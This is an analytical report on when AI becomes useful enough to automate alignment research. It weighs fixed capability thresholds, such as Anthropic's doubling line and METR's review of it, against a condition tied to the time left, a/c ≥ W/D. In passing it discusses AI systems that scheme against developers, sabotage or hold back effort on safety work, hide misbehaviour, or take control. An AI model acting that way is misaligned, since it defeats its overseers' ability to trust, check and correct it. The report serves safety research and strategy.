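# When is AI useful enough for alignment research? Defining the threshold by the time left before dangerous capability

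## What "useful enough" means and why a definition is needed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Researchers devise training methods that shape a system's aims, build tools for reading the inner workings of neural networks, and monitor systems for signs of cheating. Whether a system is aligned depends on what it tries to do, not on how competent it is. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, gives two examples of aligned systems: one that tries to meet its user's demands but is too stupid to succeed, and one that runs a huge phishing campaign for a scammer.

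An AI system reaches dangerous capability when it could cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as taking control from humans, if its aims were wrong. A system past that level may never do any harm, but people's safety then depends on its aims.

Researchers want to finish the alignment work before any system gets that far, but there are few of them. Transformer reports that about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025. Several companies therefore plan to have AI do much of the work. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, reasoned that existing alignment methods depended on people supervising the AI, and that people would not be able to supervise systems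 much smarter than themselves. The team later collapsed, but OpenAI kept the goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, both on alignment and on making AI more capable. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that building this researcher and working through the alignment problem with it is by far the company's most urgent priority. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is running similar experiments. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a post by frmsaul on the forum LessWrong, even calls AI help with safety research the labs' main alignment strategy.

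Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest argument for the plan in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Working out how to build superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Carlsmith compares two ways of doing this work. People could do it all themselves, or they could first build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts, then continue with its help. He argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could do the whole job alone should also think they could build this AI, and the rest of the work would then go faster.

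That seems right, but it shows only that the route through an AI researcher is possible if the humans-only route is. It doesn't show that there would be enough time to finish, and Carlsmith himself lists running out of time, even with such an AI available, among the serious ways to fail.

### Two feedback loops

Alignment research and capabilities research require overlapping skills, which creates a problem. An AI that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results for an alignment team can do the same for a team in the same organization that is trying to make the next model more capable.

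Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help with research on AI capabilities, which produces more capable systems that do more and better work in the next round. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's September account both report that AI is already speeding up research at the two companies, though people still choose the direction of that research.

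In the safety loop, developers use AI systems that they can use safely to improve three things: methods of making more capable systems safe, which is where alignment research belongs, assessments of how risky a given step would be, and means of holding development back when the risk is too high. Progress on these lets developers safely use a more capable generation of systems, which then does the next round of safety work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it. He expects disaster if large amounts of AI labour go into capabilities while alignment research still depends on human labour, unless the alignment problem turns out to be easy or developers slow down a great deal.

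The safety loop is hard to separate from the capabilities loop, so a company can't easily run it alone. Carlsmith notes in passing that a company that stops advancing its systems also stops supplying its safety researchers with better AI. Results from each kind of research also help the other. Pachocki points out that training models on human feedback, a technique from alignment research, was key to the first AI assistants, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only through advances in reasoning models.

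There is also no reason to expect the loops to run at the same speed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, since developers cannot easily tell whether it is improving when a system may be hiding its misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) similarly says that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research.

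### The sweet spot and its two edges

There may be a range of AI capability worth aiming for, between AI that is too weak to help and AI that is too dangerous to use. Carlsmith calls it the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and gives it two conditions. First, the most advanced systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work, if developers can get them to do it. Second, disempowering humanity is not an option for these systems, given the precautions people have taken. He counts something as an option if it would succeed with more than a trivial probability.

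So the range has a lower edge, where AI becomes useful enough, and an upper edge, where it becomes dangerous. This report is about how to define the lower edge, or usefulness threshold, which is the point at which AI helps alignment research enough to matter for strategy.

Carlsmith describes the lower edge with the word "radically", which he doesn't quantify, and he says that usefulness comes along a spectrum. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, and where it should go depends on what people want to do when they reach it and what they want to use the AI for. He suggests, for instance, that AI might become good enough to help companies or countries strike agreements before it becomes good enough to do alignment research.

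The upper edge can move, since better monitoring and containment let people work safely with more capable systems. It may also lie below the lower edge, in which case there is no sweet spot, because systems become able to take control before they become much use for safety. Or the sweet spot may exist, but development may pass through it too fast for anyone to get much done. A definition that mentions only a level of ability doesn't account for this last possibility, because AI could reach that level and still be no help.

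This picture places AI on a single scale of capability, which a reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay called an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Pachocki observes that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. The abilities that make it dangerous may differ from those that make it useful. For example, a system could be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging which alignment experiments are worth running.

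### What depends on the definition

Companies have to decide when to move people and computing power into automated alignment research. One of Carlsmith's worries is "premature effort", in which a team wastes time building around AI that is not yet good enough, when waiting for slightly better AI would have got the same work done far more efficiently. But a company that waits can also lose time if its team, tools and hardware are not ready when the AI is. Computing power in particular is likely to be in use for other work by then. In August 2026 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on work with its Astra models. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra models fell by 59 percent, and growth in work on other models made up for about 85 percent of that fall. The figures do not separate alignment work from the rest, but they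 suggest that freed capacity is put to another use within days unless someone has reserved it beforehand.

When to slow down also depends on the threshold. Carlsmith argues that a company able to hold back for only a few months can achieve more by doing so inside the sweet spot than before it, because it can fill those months with AI-driven safety work. He also argues that holding back later means working with systems already able to disempower humanity. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a careful company with a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors, bases its timetable on this idea. The company prepares until AI has roughly tripled the labour going into AI research and development. The planners expect AI to become very useful for safety work at about that point, and they also begin to worry seriously then about systems that scheme against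 their developers. The company continues until its systems are capable enough, after some further training, to take over both AI development and technical safety work. It then stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.

Under such a plan, a company that sets the threshold too low will use up its lead working with mediocre assistants, and one that sets it too high may no longer control what it has built. The roadmap adds that if AI turns out to be comparatively bad at the conceptual, hard-to-check part of alignment research, it may already be accelerating AI development enormously by the time it is good enough. Even with every part of the plan in place, the planners call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome, because the plan assumes so little time and so few resources.

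Carlsmith does not consider the argument for a late slowdown conclusive. Companies may get better at restraint by practising it early, rather than using up a limited supply, and people have good reason to doubt a company that races towards dangerous capability while promising to slow down at the last moment. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic favoured having the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research, among other things, could keep up. A company that wanted to use this option would still have to say how it would know when to slow down.

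A definition is also needed to decide when a company may say that its plan is working. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In the same document, OpenAI warns that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". OpenAI may well have reached that level of ability, but this does not settle whether its plan is on course, because alignment and safety could still fall behind.

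Anthropic has been careful in its own claims. In April 2026 it reported that a team of Claude models had done very well on one alignment problem, but said this did not make them general-purpose alignment scientists, because its researchers had picked a problem with a single objective score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August, describes its results as "early positive signals" and acknowledges that nobody had tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In both cases, though, Anthropic chose the measure and interpreted the results itself. When Transformer's reporter asked alignment researchers for a standard test of whether an AI is ready to take on their work, they knew of none, and of no consensus on what would count as "good enough". In late November 2026, frmsaul could point to benchmarks for particular parts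 of safety research, but to no large benchmark covering the whole field.

The lack of an agreed standard matters more if bad alignment research is hard to spot, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that it may be. According to the paper, even AI agents with no intention of sabotaging the work could produce safety assessments that are compelling but catastrophically misleading, because so much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A company could therefore sincerely believe that its plan was succeeding when it was not. Writing the threshold down in advance, in terms that outsiders can check, would not remove that danger, but it would make it harder to redefine success to fit whatever the AI happened to produce.

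### Five quantities

"Safety progress takes time," Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and a company that lacks enough of it at any stage of development fails. Defining how much is enough requires five quantities, which are easier to keep apart with the example of a village that is getting a new main road. The villagers want a footbridge in place before the traffic starts. One crew is building the road, another is building the bridge, and both can hire the same machines.

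- The time left, T, is the calendar time from a given date until dangerous capability arrives. In the village, it is the number of months until the first cars come through.
- The outstanding work, W, is the alignment research still needed, in years at the pace of researchers without AI help. For the villagers it is the unbuilt part of the bridge: say, twelve months' work with hand tools.
- The capability distance, D, is the progress still to be made before dangerous capability, in years at the pace of development without AI help. This is the unbuilt stretch of road: say, twenty months' work with hand tools.
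- The alignment speed-up, a, is how many times faster alignment research goes with AI help than without it. If the bridge crew with its machines does four months' worth of hand work in a month, a is 4.
- The capability speed-up, c, is how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI help than without it. If the road crew gets through ten months' worth in a month, c is 10.

The bridge would have been ready eight months before the road if both crews had worked by hand. The machines make both crews much faster, but the bridge is now finished a month too late.

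W and D are amounts of work, so using AI does not reduce them. T does shrink, because the date arrives sooner when capabilities advance faster. Both speed-ups refer to research as a whole, so they are hard to infer from what companies can easily count. OpenAI reports that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with those figures, because the tasks that AI does worst take up a growing share of people's effort and because computing power is limited. W is the least understood of the five quantities. Nobody has a complete list of the alignment problems left to solve, and Carlsmith allows for the possibility that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough.

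A fixed threshold specifies a level of ability or a speed-up, such as matching the best human researchers. A relative threshold also requires the speed-up to be large enough to finish the outstanding work in the time left before dangerous capability. Some people reject both thresholds because they expect no speed-up to be large enough in time. Others reply that governments and companies partly control how much time is left, since they can deliberately slow the advance of capabilities.

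## The case for a fixed threshold

The best-known plans for automating alignment research set a level of ability as their goal. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike (2022) borrowed the start-up idea of a minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that customers can use. He argued that researchers can succeed by building "a system that allows us to bootstrap better alignment techniques", without having to solve the alignment problem once and for all. They would use the system to find better methods, use those methods to align a more capable system, and then repeat the process with that one.

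In July 2023 OpenAI made this a company goal with its plan to build a roughly human-level alignment researcher, which would use vast amounts of computing power to work on aligning superintelligence. It gave Leike and Sutskever's Superalignment team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team with more than three years remaining. The four years were a target for the team's work and not part of the definition, so an AI that reached human level in 2035 would have met the definition just as well as one that reached it in 2027.

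In 2025 Carlsmith kept Leike's term and defined it more precisely. His "alignment MVP" is AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research "at or above the level of top human experts". The word "all" excludes a system that writes code and runs experiments superbly but cannot judge which ideas are worth testing. "Safely" excludes a system that could do the work but sabotages it or holds back effort. An AI can meet the definition while people still supervise it. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play any meaningful role in keeping the research safe and good. Supervision before that point need not slow the research much, since people could check results as they come out and step in only when they find a problem.

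### Why fix a level

Evaluators can test for a level of ability without knowing when AI will become dangerous. To find out whether a system matches top alignment researchers, they could give both the same problems and compare the results. They would not need to estimate the outstanding work, W, or the time left, T, which nobody can measure today.

A fixed level is also easier to use in a commitment. A company can commit to certain precautions once its AI can do a certain job, and outsiders can later check whether it can. If the company had tied the same precautions to the time left, it could postpone them by publishing a forecast that puts dangerous capability further away. Regulators could also compare two companies that use the same level, even if their leaders disagree widely about when danger will come.

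A fixed threshold does not change when forecasts do, and forecasts can change overnight. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its systems. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought that, taken at face value, it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Anyone who defined the threshold by the time left would have had to raise it that day, although no AI system had become better or worse at alignment research.

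### Anthropic's twofold line

Anthropic has a fixed capability threshold in force, and in 2026 other people tried to check it. Their attempts are a better test of these advantages than a threshold that exists only in an essay.

The threshold is part of Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways of reaching it. One is for the company's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

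- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate. The doubling has to hold against the rate that it would expect without significant AI help, and also against the fastest rate that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
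- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power for training over a given period and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A company moving at double the rate would make two periods' progress in the time one used to take, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

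This is close to requiring the capability speed-up, c, to reach 2, but it is stricter. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, but AI help keeps it at the old pace. Then c is 2, even though progress is no faster than before. Anthropic revised the wording in July to rule out such cases. It wants the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an ever faster rate.

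Doubling the rate of progress also takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. In Cotra's rough calculation, if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, progress on algorithms grows only with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise about 4 to 9 times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, she estimates that Anthropic would by now need about a tenfold increase, but calls this very uncertain. The same company could therefore be "twice as fast" in progress and "ten times as fast" in labour, so a fixed threshold is useful for comparing companies only if it specifies which of these it refers to.

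Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and reports on all of this that at least one independent expert will review. Anthropic promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances. For instance, it would delay if it had, or was about to have, a model past the threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

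Under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic would have stopped training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, and that one executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that commits to a fixed threshold can therefore still change what happens when it is crossed.

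### Had Anthropic crossed it?

In February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that being confident of this took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, among other problems.

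In the public version of its next report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

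METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible, though not likely, that those models had already crossed the line by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. The two sides were working from almost the same number and disagreed mainly about how to describe it to the public.

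Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Writing in a personal capacity on 6 November, she concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She was looking at a later period, the year to October 2026, in which METR had found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as in the year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times, so a threshold of 2 was well within the margin of error.

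Four days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its investor prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

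A good part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each source covers and for what period. METR's review was about the models of mid-July, Cotra wrote about the year to October, and Anthropic's announcement was about what it expected to happen next. The choice of models also mattered. Mowshowitz reports that one estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent models that Anthropic was using only internally.

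Disagreement about the causes remains. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced its 2025 speed-up, though it believed that AI had since become a key factor. Cotra reports METR's view that AI is now probably the large majority of the reason progress is still so fast. Outsiders cannot judge this because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

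### How well the advantages held up

An outside organisation used Anthropic's own definition and data to challenge the company's public wording, without anyone having to estimate when AI could take control from humans. That is a success for a fixed threshold. It would have been much harder to hold the company to a promise that depended on W and T.

However, the threshold was less stable than its defenders might hope. It did not change with forecasts of danger, but Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The April change settled whether "doubling" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. If Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right, this change was substantive, because the two readings differ several-fold.

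The word "expect" also brought back forecasting, for a good reason. Benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, and by November Anthropic had told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A company that waits for proof will therefore act late. But outsiders can't easily check a decision based on expectations, and Anthropic also redacted forecasts for its future models. Still, predicting its own next few models is probably much easier for a company than predicting when an AI could seize control, since it has the training data and soon finds out whether it was right.

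Comparisons between companies are also weaker than they look, because each company would measure the doubling against its own past pace. A company that started out slow could double its pace and still be slower than a rival whose pace had not doubled.

All of this concerns capabilities, where researchers at least have numbers to argue about. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, including a lot of capabilities research, they only have to check whether a clear metric went up. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people can test claims with experiments and mathematics. But some of it is conceptual, and people have little way to evaluate that except by thinking about it. His milestone covers all the cognitive tasks, so anyone who tests for it has to judge the conceptual work as well.

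Readers who discussed Leike's post in 2022 disagreed about how serious this is. One imagined 2^200 possible proposals that would look promising to a human reviewer, of which only 2^100 would produce aligned AI. A system that chose among them only by how good they looked would almost never pick one that worked, and making it better at pleasing the reviewer would not help. Another reader replied that the same argument applies to proposals written by people, who do sometimes produce good ones. That reader thought it generally easier to recognise good work than to produce it, as in mathematics and physics, but placed alignment somewhere in the middle. The counting argument does seem to prove too much. Still, to the extent that reviewers cannot tell good conceptual work from bad, they also cannot tell whether an AI has reached expert level at it, so nobody can test for the milestone.

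### The same level at different times

Suppose people could test whether an AI had reached the milestone. Carlsmith's claim that the milestone is no harder to reach than aligned superintelligence is plausible, because an aligned superintelligence could itself do expert-level alignment research safely, so anyone who knew how to build one would already know how to meet the definition. Building an AI researcher first might even work where humans alone would fail, because people might be able to build the researcher but not do the remaining work without its help.

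Carlsmith also thinks that using an AI researcher is probably faster and more likely to succeed for any given budget of time, computing power and labour. He observes that developers already assume something similar about capabilities. They usually expect to automate the research before building superintelligence, rather than do all the work themselves.

None of this shows that there is enough time, or how much easier it is to reach the milestone than to solve the whole problem. Carlsmith believes it is much easier but accepts that others may dispute this. If it is only a little easier, people will have used most of their time by the time they reach the milestone.

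He comes closest to the question of timing when he considers which abilities AI will acquire first. He expects that any AI able to take control from humans would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He infers that someone will probably have sufficiently capable AI for "at least some period" before a loss of control. That doesn't strictly follow, since an AI might take control first and deal with its own alignment problem later. Even if he is right about the order, "some period" could be several years or a few weeks, and developers would have to spend part of it learning how to get alignment research from the AI safely.

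The length of that period matters a great deal. If expert-level AI makes alignment research ten times faster and 15 years of work remain, the work will take 18 months. If AI reaches this level three years before dangerous capability, researchers can finish and have another 18 months to check the results. If it does so three months before, they will complete two and a half years' worth of work and leave twelve and a half undone. The same AI would pass the same test in both cases. But a company in the first position could sensibly build its strategy around automated alignment research, whereas a company in the second would urgently need another plan, such as stopping.

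A defender of fixed thresholds can reply that these are separate questions, and that it is clearer to establish what an AI can do before asking whether there is time to use it. Carlsmith defines the milestone without mentioning time, and only then considers how people could reach it and still fail, for instance by running out of time or by investing too little computing power, staff and money. He calls these practical failures extremely serious and says he has no "fancy responses" to them. In his view, people have to put in the work and make time for it.

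Keeping the questions separate is good practice when measuring AI systems. But it means a company cannot conclude from reaching the threshold that its AI is useful enough to rely on, which is what it wanted the threshold for. A reader who replied to Leike in 2022 had already listed enough time before danger, or a large enough speed-up, among the requirements of Leike's plan.

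## The case for measuring usefulness against the time left

The reader who raised the question of time with Leike in 2022 was Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, she first restated his claim: researchers only have to align fairly narrow models that are slightly better than people at alignment research, and they may be able to do so without any conceptual breakthrough. She took the plan to rely on recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants to help them judge the work of other AI systems. She then listed what the claim required:

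- Developers can build models that are capable of alignment research and not dangerous in themselves, and recursive reward modelling can align them well enough for people to get useful research out of them.
- Developers can build these models before anyone builds a more dangerous kind, which people could make safe only with further progress in alignment.
- The models exist for long enough before danger, or speed up alignment research by enough, that progress in this period is about as large as all earlier progress, or larger.

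Evaluators could test for the ability in the first item, but the rest of the list depends on dates and, because Barnes wrote "anyone", on other people. A careful company might have an AI that is an excellent researcher, but its most reckless competitor could still determine how long the company has to use it.

In the last item, Barnes treats time and speed as substitutes. Models do ten years' worth of research if they double its pace for five years or multiply it by twenty for six months.

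Leike also considered how fast capabilities might improve, although he defined his goal as a level of ability. He told Daniel Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that a fast takeoff, in which AI might improve a lot from week to week, was reasonably likely. He thought a really good way to keep up would be to have automated researchers that could do thousands of years of equivalent work every week. Research at that rate would be needed only if capabilities were also improving very fast.

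### Past progress, outstanding work and capability progress

Whether AI will do enough alignment research in time depends on what counts as enough. There are three candidate definitions, and the same AI can meet one but not another.

Barnes compared the AI period with past progress, which people can at least examine because it has already happened. The comparison is also a reasonable way to decide where to put effort. If AI will help produce more alignment research than everyone has produced so far, preparing for that period may matter more than anything researchers could finish today. In another comment, Barnes gave about a 30 percent probability to the view that alignment work has the most leverage during the period when models can do alignment research.

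But past progress is a poor guide to safety. If a field has done two years' worth of work and has forty left, AI that adds another two years' worth meets Barnes's condition, yet 38 years' worth remain. A field that has done thirty years' worth and needs only three more would fail the condition even if AI helped it finish. The condition is also easier to meet when people have done less beforehand, which is when a safety threshold should be harder to meet.

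It makes more sense to compare the AI period with the outstanding work, W, because W has to be finished before dangerous capability arrives. But nobody knows how large W is.

The last option is to measure usefulness against the progress capabilities make over the same period. On this view, AI is useful enough if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities, which is one way to read Carlsmith's hope that the safety loop will outpace the capability loop. Leike argued to Filan that if AI automated many tasks and both communities benefited equally, alignment would gain a lot more, because the capabilities community was already much larger.

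Whether that is right depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If each group gets 1,000 AI researchers as good as the human ones, the alignment workforce grows elevenfold and the capabilities workforce only doubles. But if every person gets ten AI researchers, both workforces grow elevenfold, and the alignment workforce is still a tenth the size of the capabilities workforce.

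The second case looks closer to how companies behave, because AI researchers run on computing power and companies decide who gets it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper that models a period of rapid AI progress, assumes that a lab going at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. With that split, there would be ten AI researchers on capabilities for every one on safety, the same ratio as among the people in the example. Leike's argument therefore holds only if companies give alignment a larger share of AI labour than it now has of human labour.

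Even if they do, the faster side can still finish later. The bridge crew in the village can work faster than the road crew and still be late if it has much more left to build.

### When the work fits into the time

A short derivation, original to this report, shows how the quantities are related. It assumes for now that both speed-ups stay constant.

Start counting on the day AI reaches the proposed threshold. From then on, D years of capability progress remain, measured at the pace of development without AI. With AI help, developers go c times faster, so dangerous capability arrives after

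T = D/c years.

During that time alignment researchers work at a times their unaided pace. By the time dangerous capability arrives, they have therefore done

a × T = aD/c years' worth of work.

They finish in time if this is at least W. Dividing both sides by D gives the condition

a/c ≥ W/D.

The left side is the advantage that AI gives to alignment over capabilities. The right side is the alignment work left for each year of capability progress left. In the village, the bridge was late because W/D was 12/20, or 0.6, and the machines gave the bridge crew an advantage of only 4/10, or 0.4.

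Now take a case in which three years of capability progress and six years of alignment work remain, so that W/D is 2.

| Alignment speed-up (a) | Capability speed-up (c) | Time left (T) | Alignment work done in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 1 (no AI help) | 3 years | 3 of 6 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 | 18 months | 3 of 6 years' worth |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 months | 3 of 6 years' worth |
| 4 | 2 | 18 months | 6 of 6 years' worth |

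An AI that made alignment and capabilities research both ten times faster would greatly help any alignment researcher who used it. But because the speed-ups cancel out, just as much alignment work would be unfinished when dangerous capability arrived as if nobody had built the AI. It would meet a fixed threshold of "ten times faster" and the AI in the last row would not, even though only the AI in the last row gets the work finished.

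The AI that speeds up alignment research tenfold would be enough if developers stopped advancing capabilities while they used it. Six years of work would take a little over seven months at ten times the pace.

The ratio that alignment needs also changes. If both kinds of research go equally fast, W and D shrink by the same amount, so W stays three years larger than D but the ratio between them grows. When one year of capability progress remains, four years of alignment work remain, and alignment research has to go four times as fast as capabilities from then on. With half a year of capability progress left, it has to go seven times as fast. Carlsmith is right that a team can waste effort by building around AI that is not yet good enough, but waiting for better AI also raises the standard it has to meet.

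If W is smaller than D, people would finish in time without any AI, so the condition holds even for an AI that does nothing. Calling an AI useful therefore also requires showing that it contributed to the work. AI can also do harm in this case. Suppose two years of alignment work and three years of capability progress remain, so that without AI researchers would finish with a year to spare. If AI doubles the pace of alignment research and quadruples the pace of capability progress, researchers have only nine months left, in which they do a year and a half's worth of the work.

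Competition between developers can worsen both sides of the ratio, raising c and lowering a. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing shortens the period in which AI systems at any given level of capability can make progress on safety research. Fierce competition also gives developers a reason to put most of their people and AI systems to work on capabilities or on fending off rivals. The paper adds that racing also diminishes risk evaluation, which makes up much of safety research.

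### Speed-ups that change along the way

Speed-ups will not stay constant in practice, since each new generation of AI is more helpful than the last. The general condition adds up the work done on each day until dangerous capability arrives:

∫₀ᵀ a(t) dt ≥ W.

Here a(t) is the alignment speed-up at time t, and T is the date when capability progress, added up the same way, reaches D. Suppose AI makes alignment research two times as fast as it would be without AI for a year, then eight times as fast for the last six months. Researchers do two years' worth of work in the first year and four years' worth in the last six months. Two thirds of the research then comes from the last third of the time, when the AI systems doing it are closest to being dangerous and people have the most reason to doubt their results.

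Whether capabilities or safety research speeds up first also matters a great deal. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the question and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly, so this is weak evidence. But if the forecast is correct and three years of capability progress remain, a tenfold speed-up would bring dangerous capability in less than four months, and a tenfold speed-up in alignment research that began in the fifth month would come too late to help.

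### The parts that AI does not speed up

AI does not help equally with every part of research, and the parts it doesn't help with limit the whole. Suppose that a share p of alignment work consists of tasks that AI makes k times faster, and that AI makes no difference to the rest. Work that used to take a year now takes (1 − p) years for the unaided tasks plus p/k years for the others. The overall speed-up is therefore

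a = 1/((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, a year's work takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, so the speed-up is about 3.6, not 10. Even if AI did its 80 percent instantly, the other 20 percent would still take a fifth of a year, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

Leike knew this, and told Filan that he wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks because that was what it took to get 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research output. By the formula, automating 99 percent of the tasks makes research at most 100 times faster, and automating 99.9 percent makes it at most 1,000 times faster. Automating the last few tasks can therefore add more speed than automating all the earlier ones, but those last tasks are probably the hardest to automate.

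Leike divided the tasks into two groups. The first resembles ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing and running experiments and looking at the results. He expected AI to become very good at this without any special effort from alignment researchers. The second includes working out which experiments would improve people's ability to supervise AI, or how to make progress on understanding the inside of a neural network. He saw automating this second group as the real job of anyone who wants alignment to speed up more than capabilities.

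The formula makes that job look even more urgent than he suggested. Suppose AI can take over 95 percent of capabilities research but only 80 percent of alignment research. If it does those tasks ten times faster than people, capabilities research speeds up about 6.9 times and alignment research about 3.6 times, so a/c is 0.52. If a better AI does the same tasks a hundred times faster than people, capabilities research speeds up 16.8 times and alignment research only 4.8 times, so a/c falls to 0.29. With three years of capability progress left, researchers would complete about a year and a half's worth of alignment work using the weaker AI but only about ten months' worth using the stronger one, because the stronger AI speeds up capabilities research so much more.

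These shares are invented, and the real imbalance could be the reverse. Capabilities research has its own slow parts, including large training runs and queues for computing power. If those slow it more than conceptual problems slow alignment research, better AI helps alignment more. Optimists and pessimists about automated alignment research disagree partly about which field has the larger share of work that AI can't speed up.

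Some research also has to happen in order. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* that alignment may have long serial dependencies, which would make it hard to scale up the work rapidly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that alignment needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to users' intent, rather than one clever idea, and that finding them will take repeated rounds of experiments. The post says AI can assist with these experiments but "will not be a magic bullet".

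Suppose the outstanding work includes ten experiments, each of which takes a month and depends on the results of the one before. Ten thousand copies of an AI can prepare for the second experiment while the first is running, but they can't start it until the first has finished. If dangerous capability is 3.6 months away, there is time for three of the ten.

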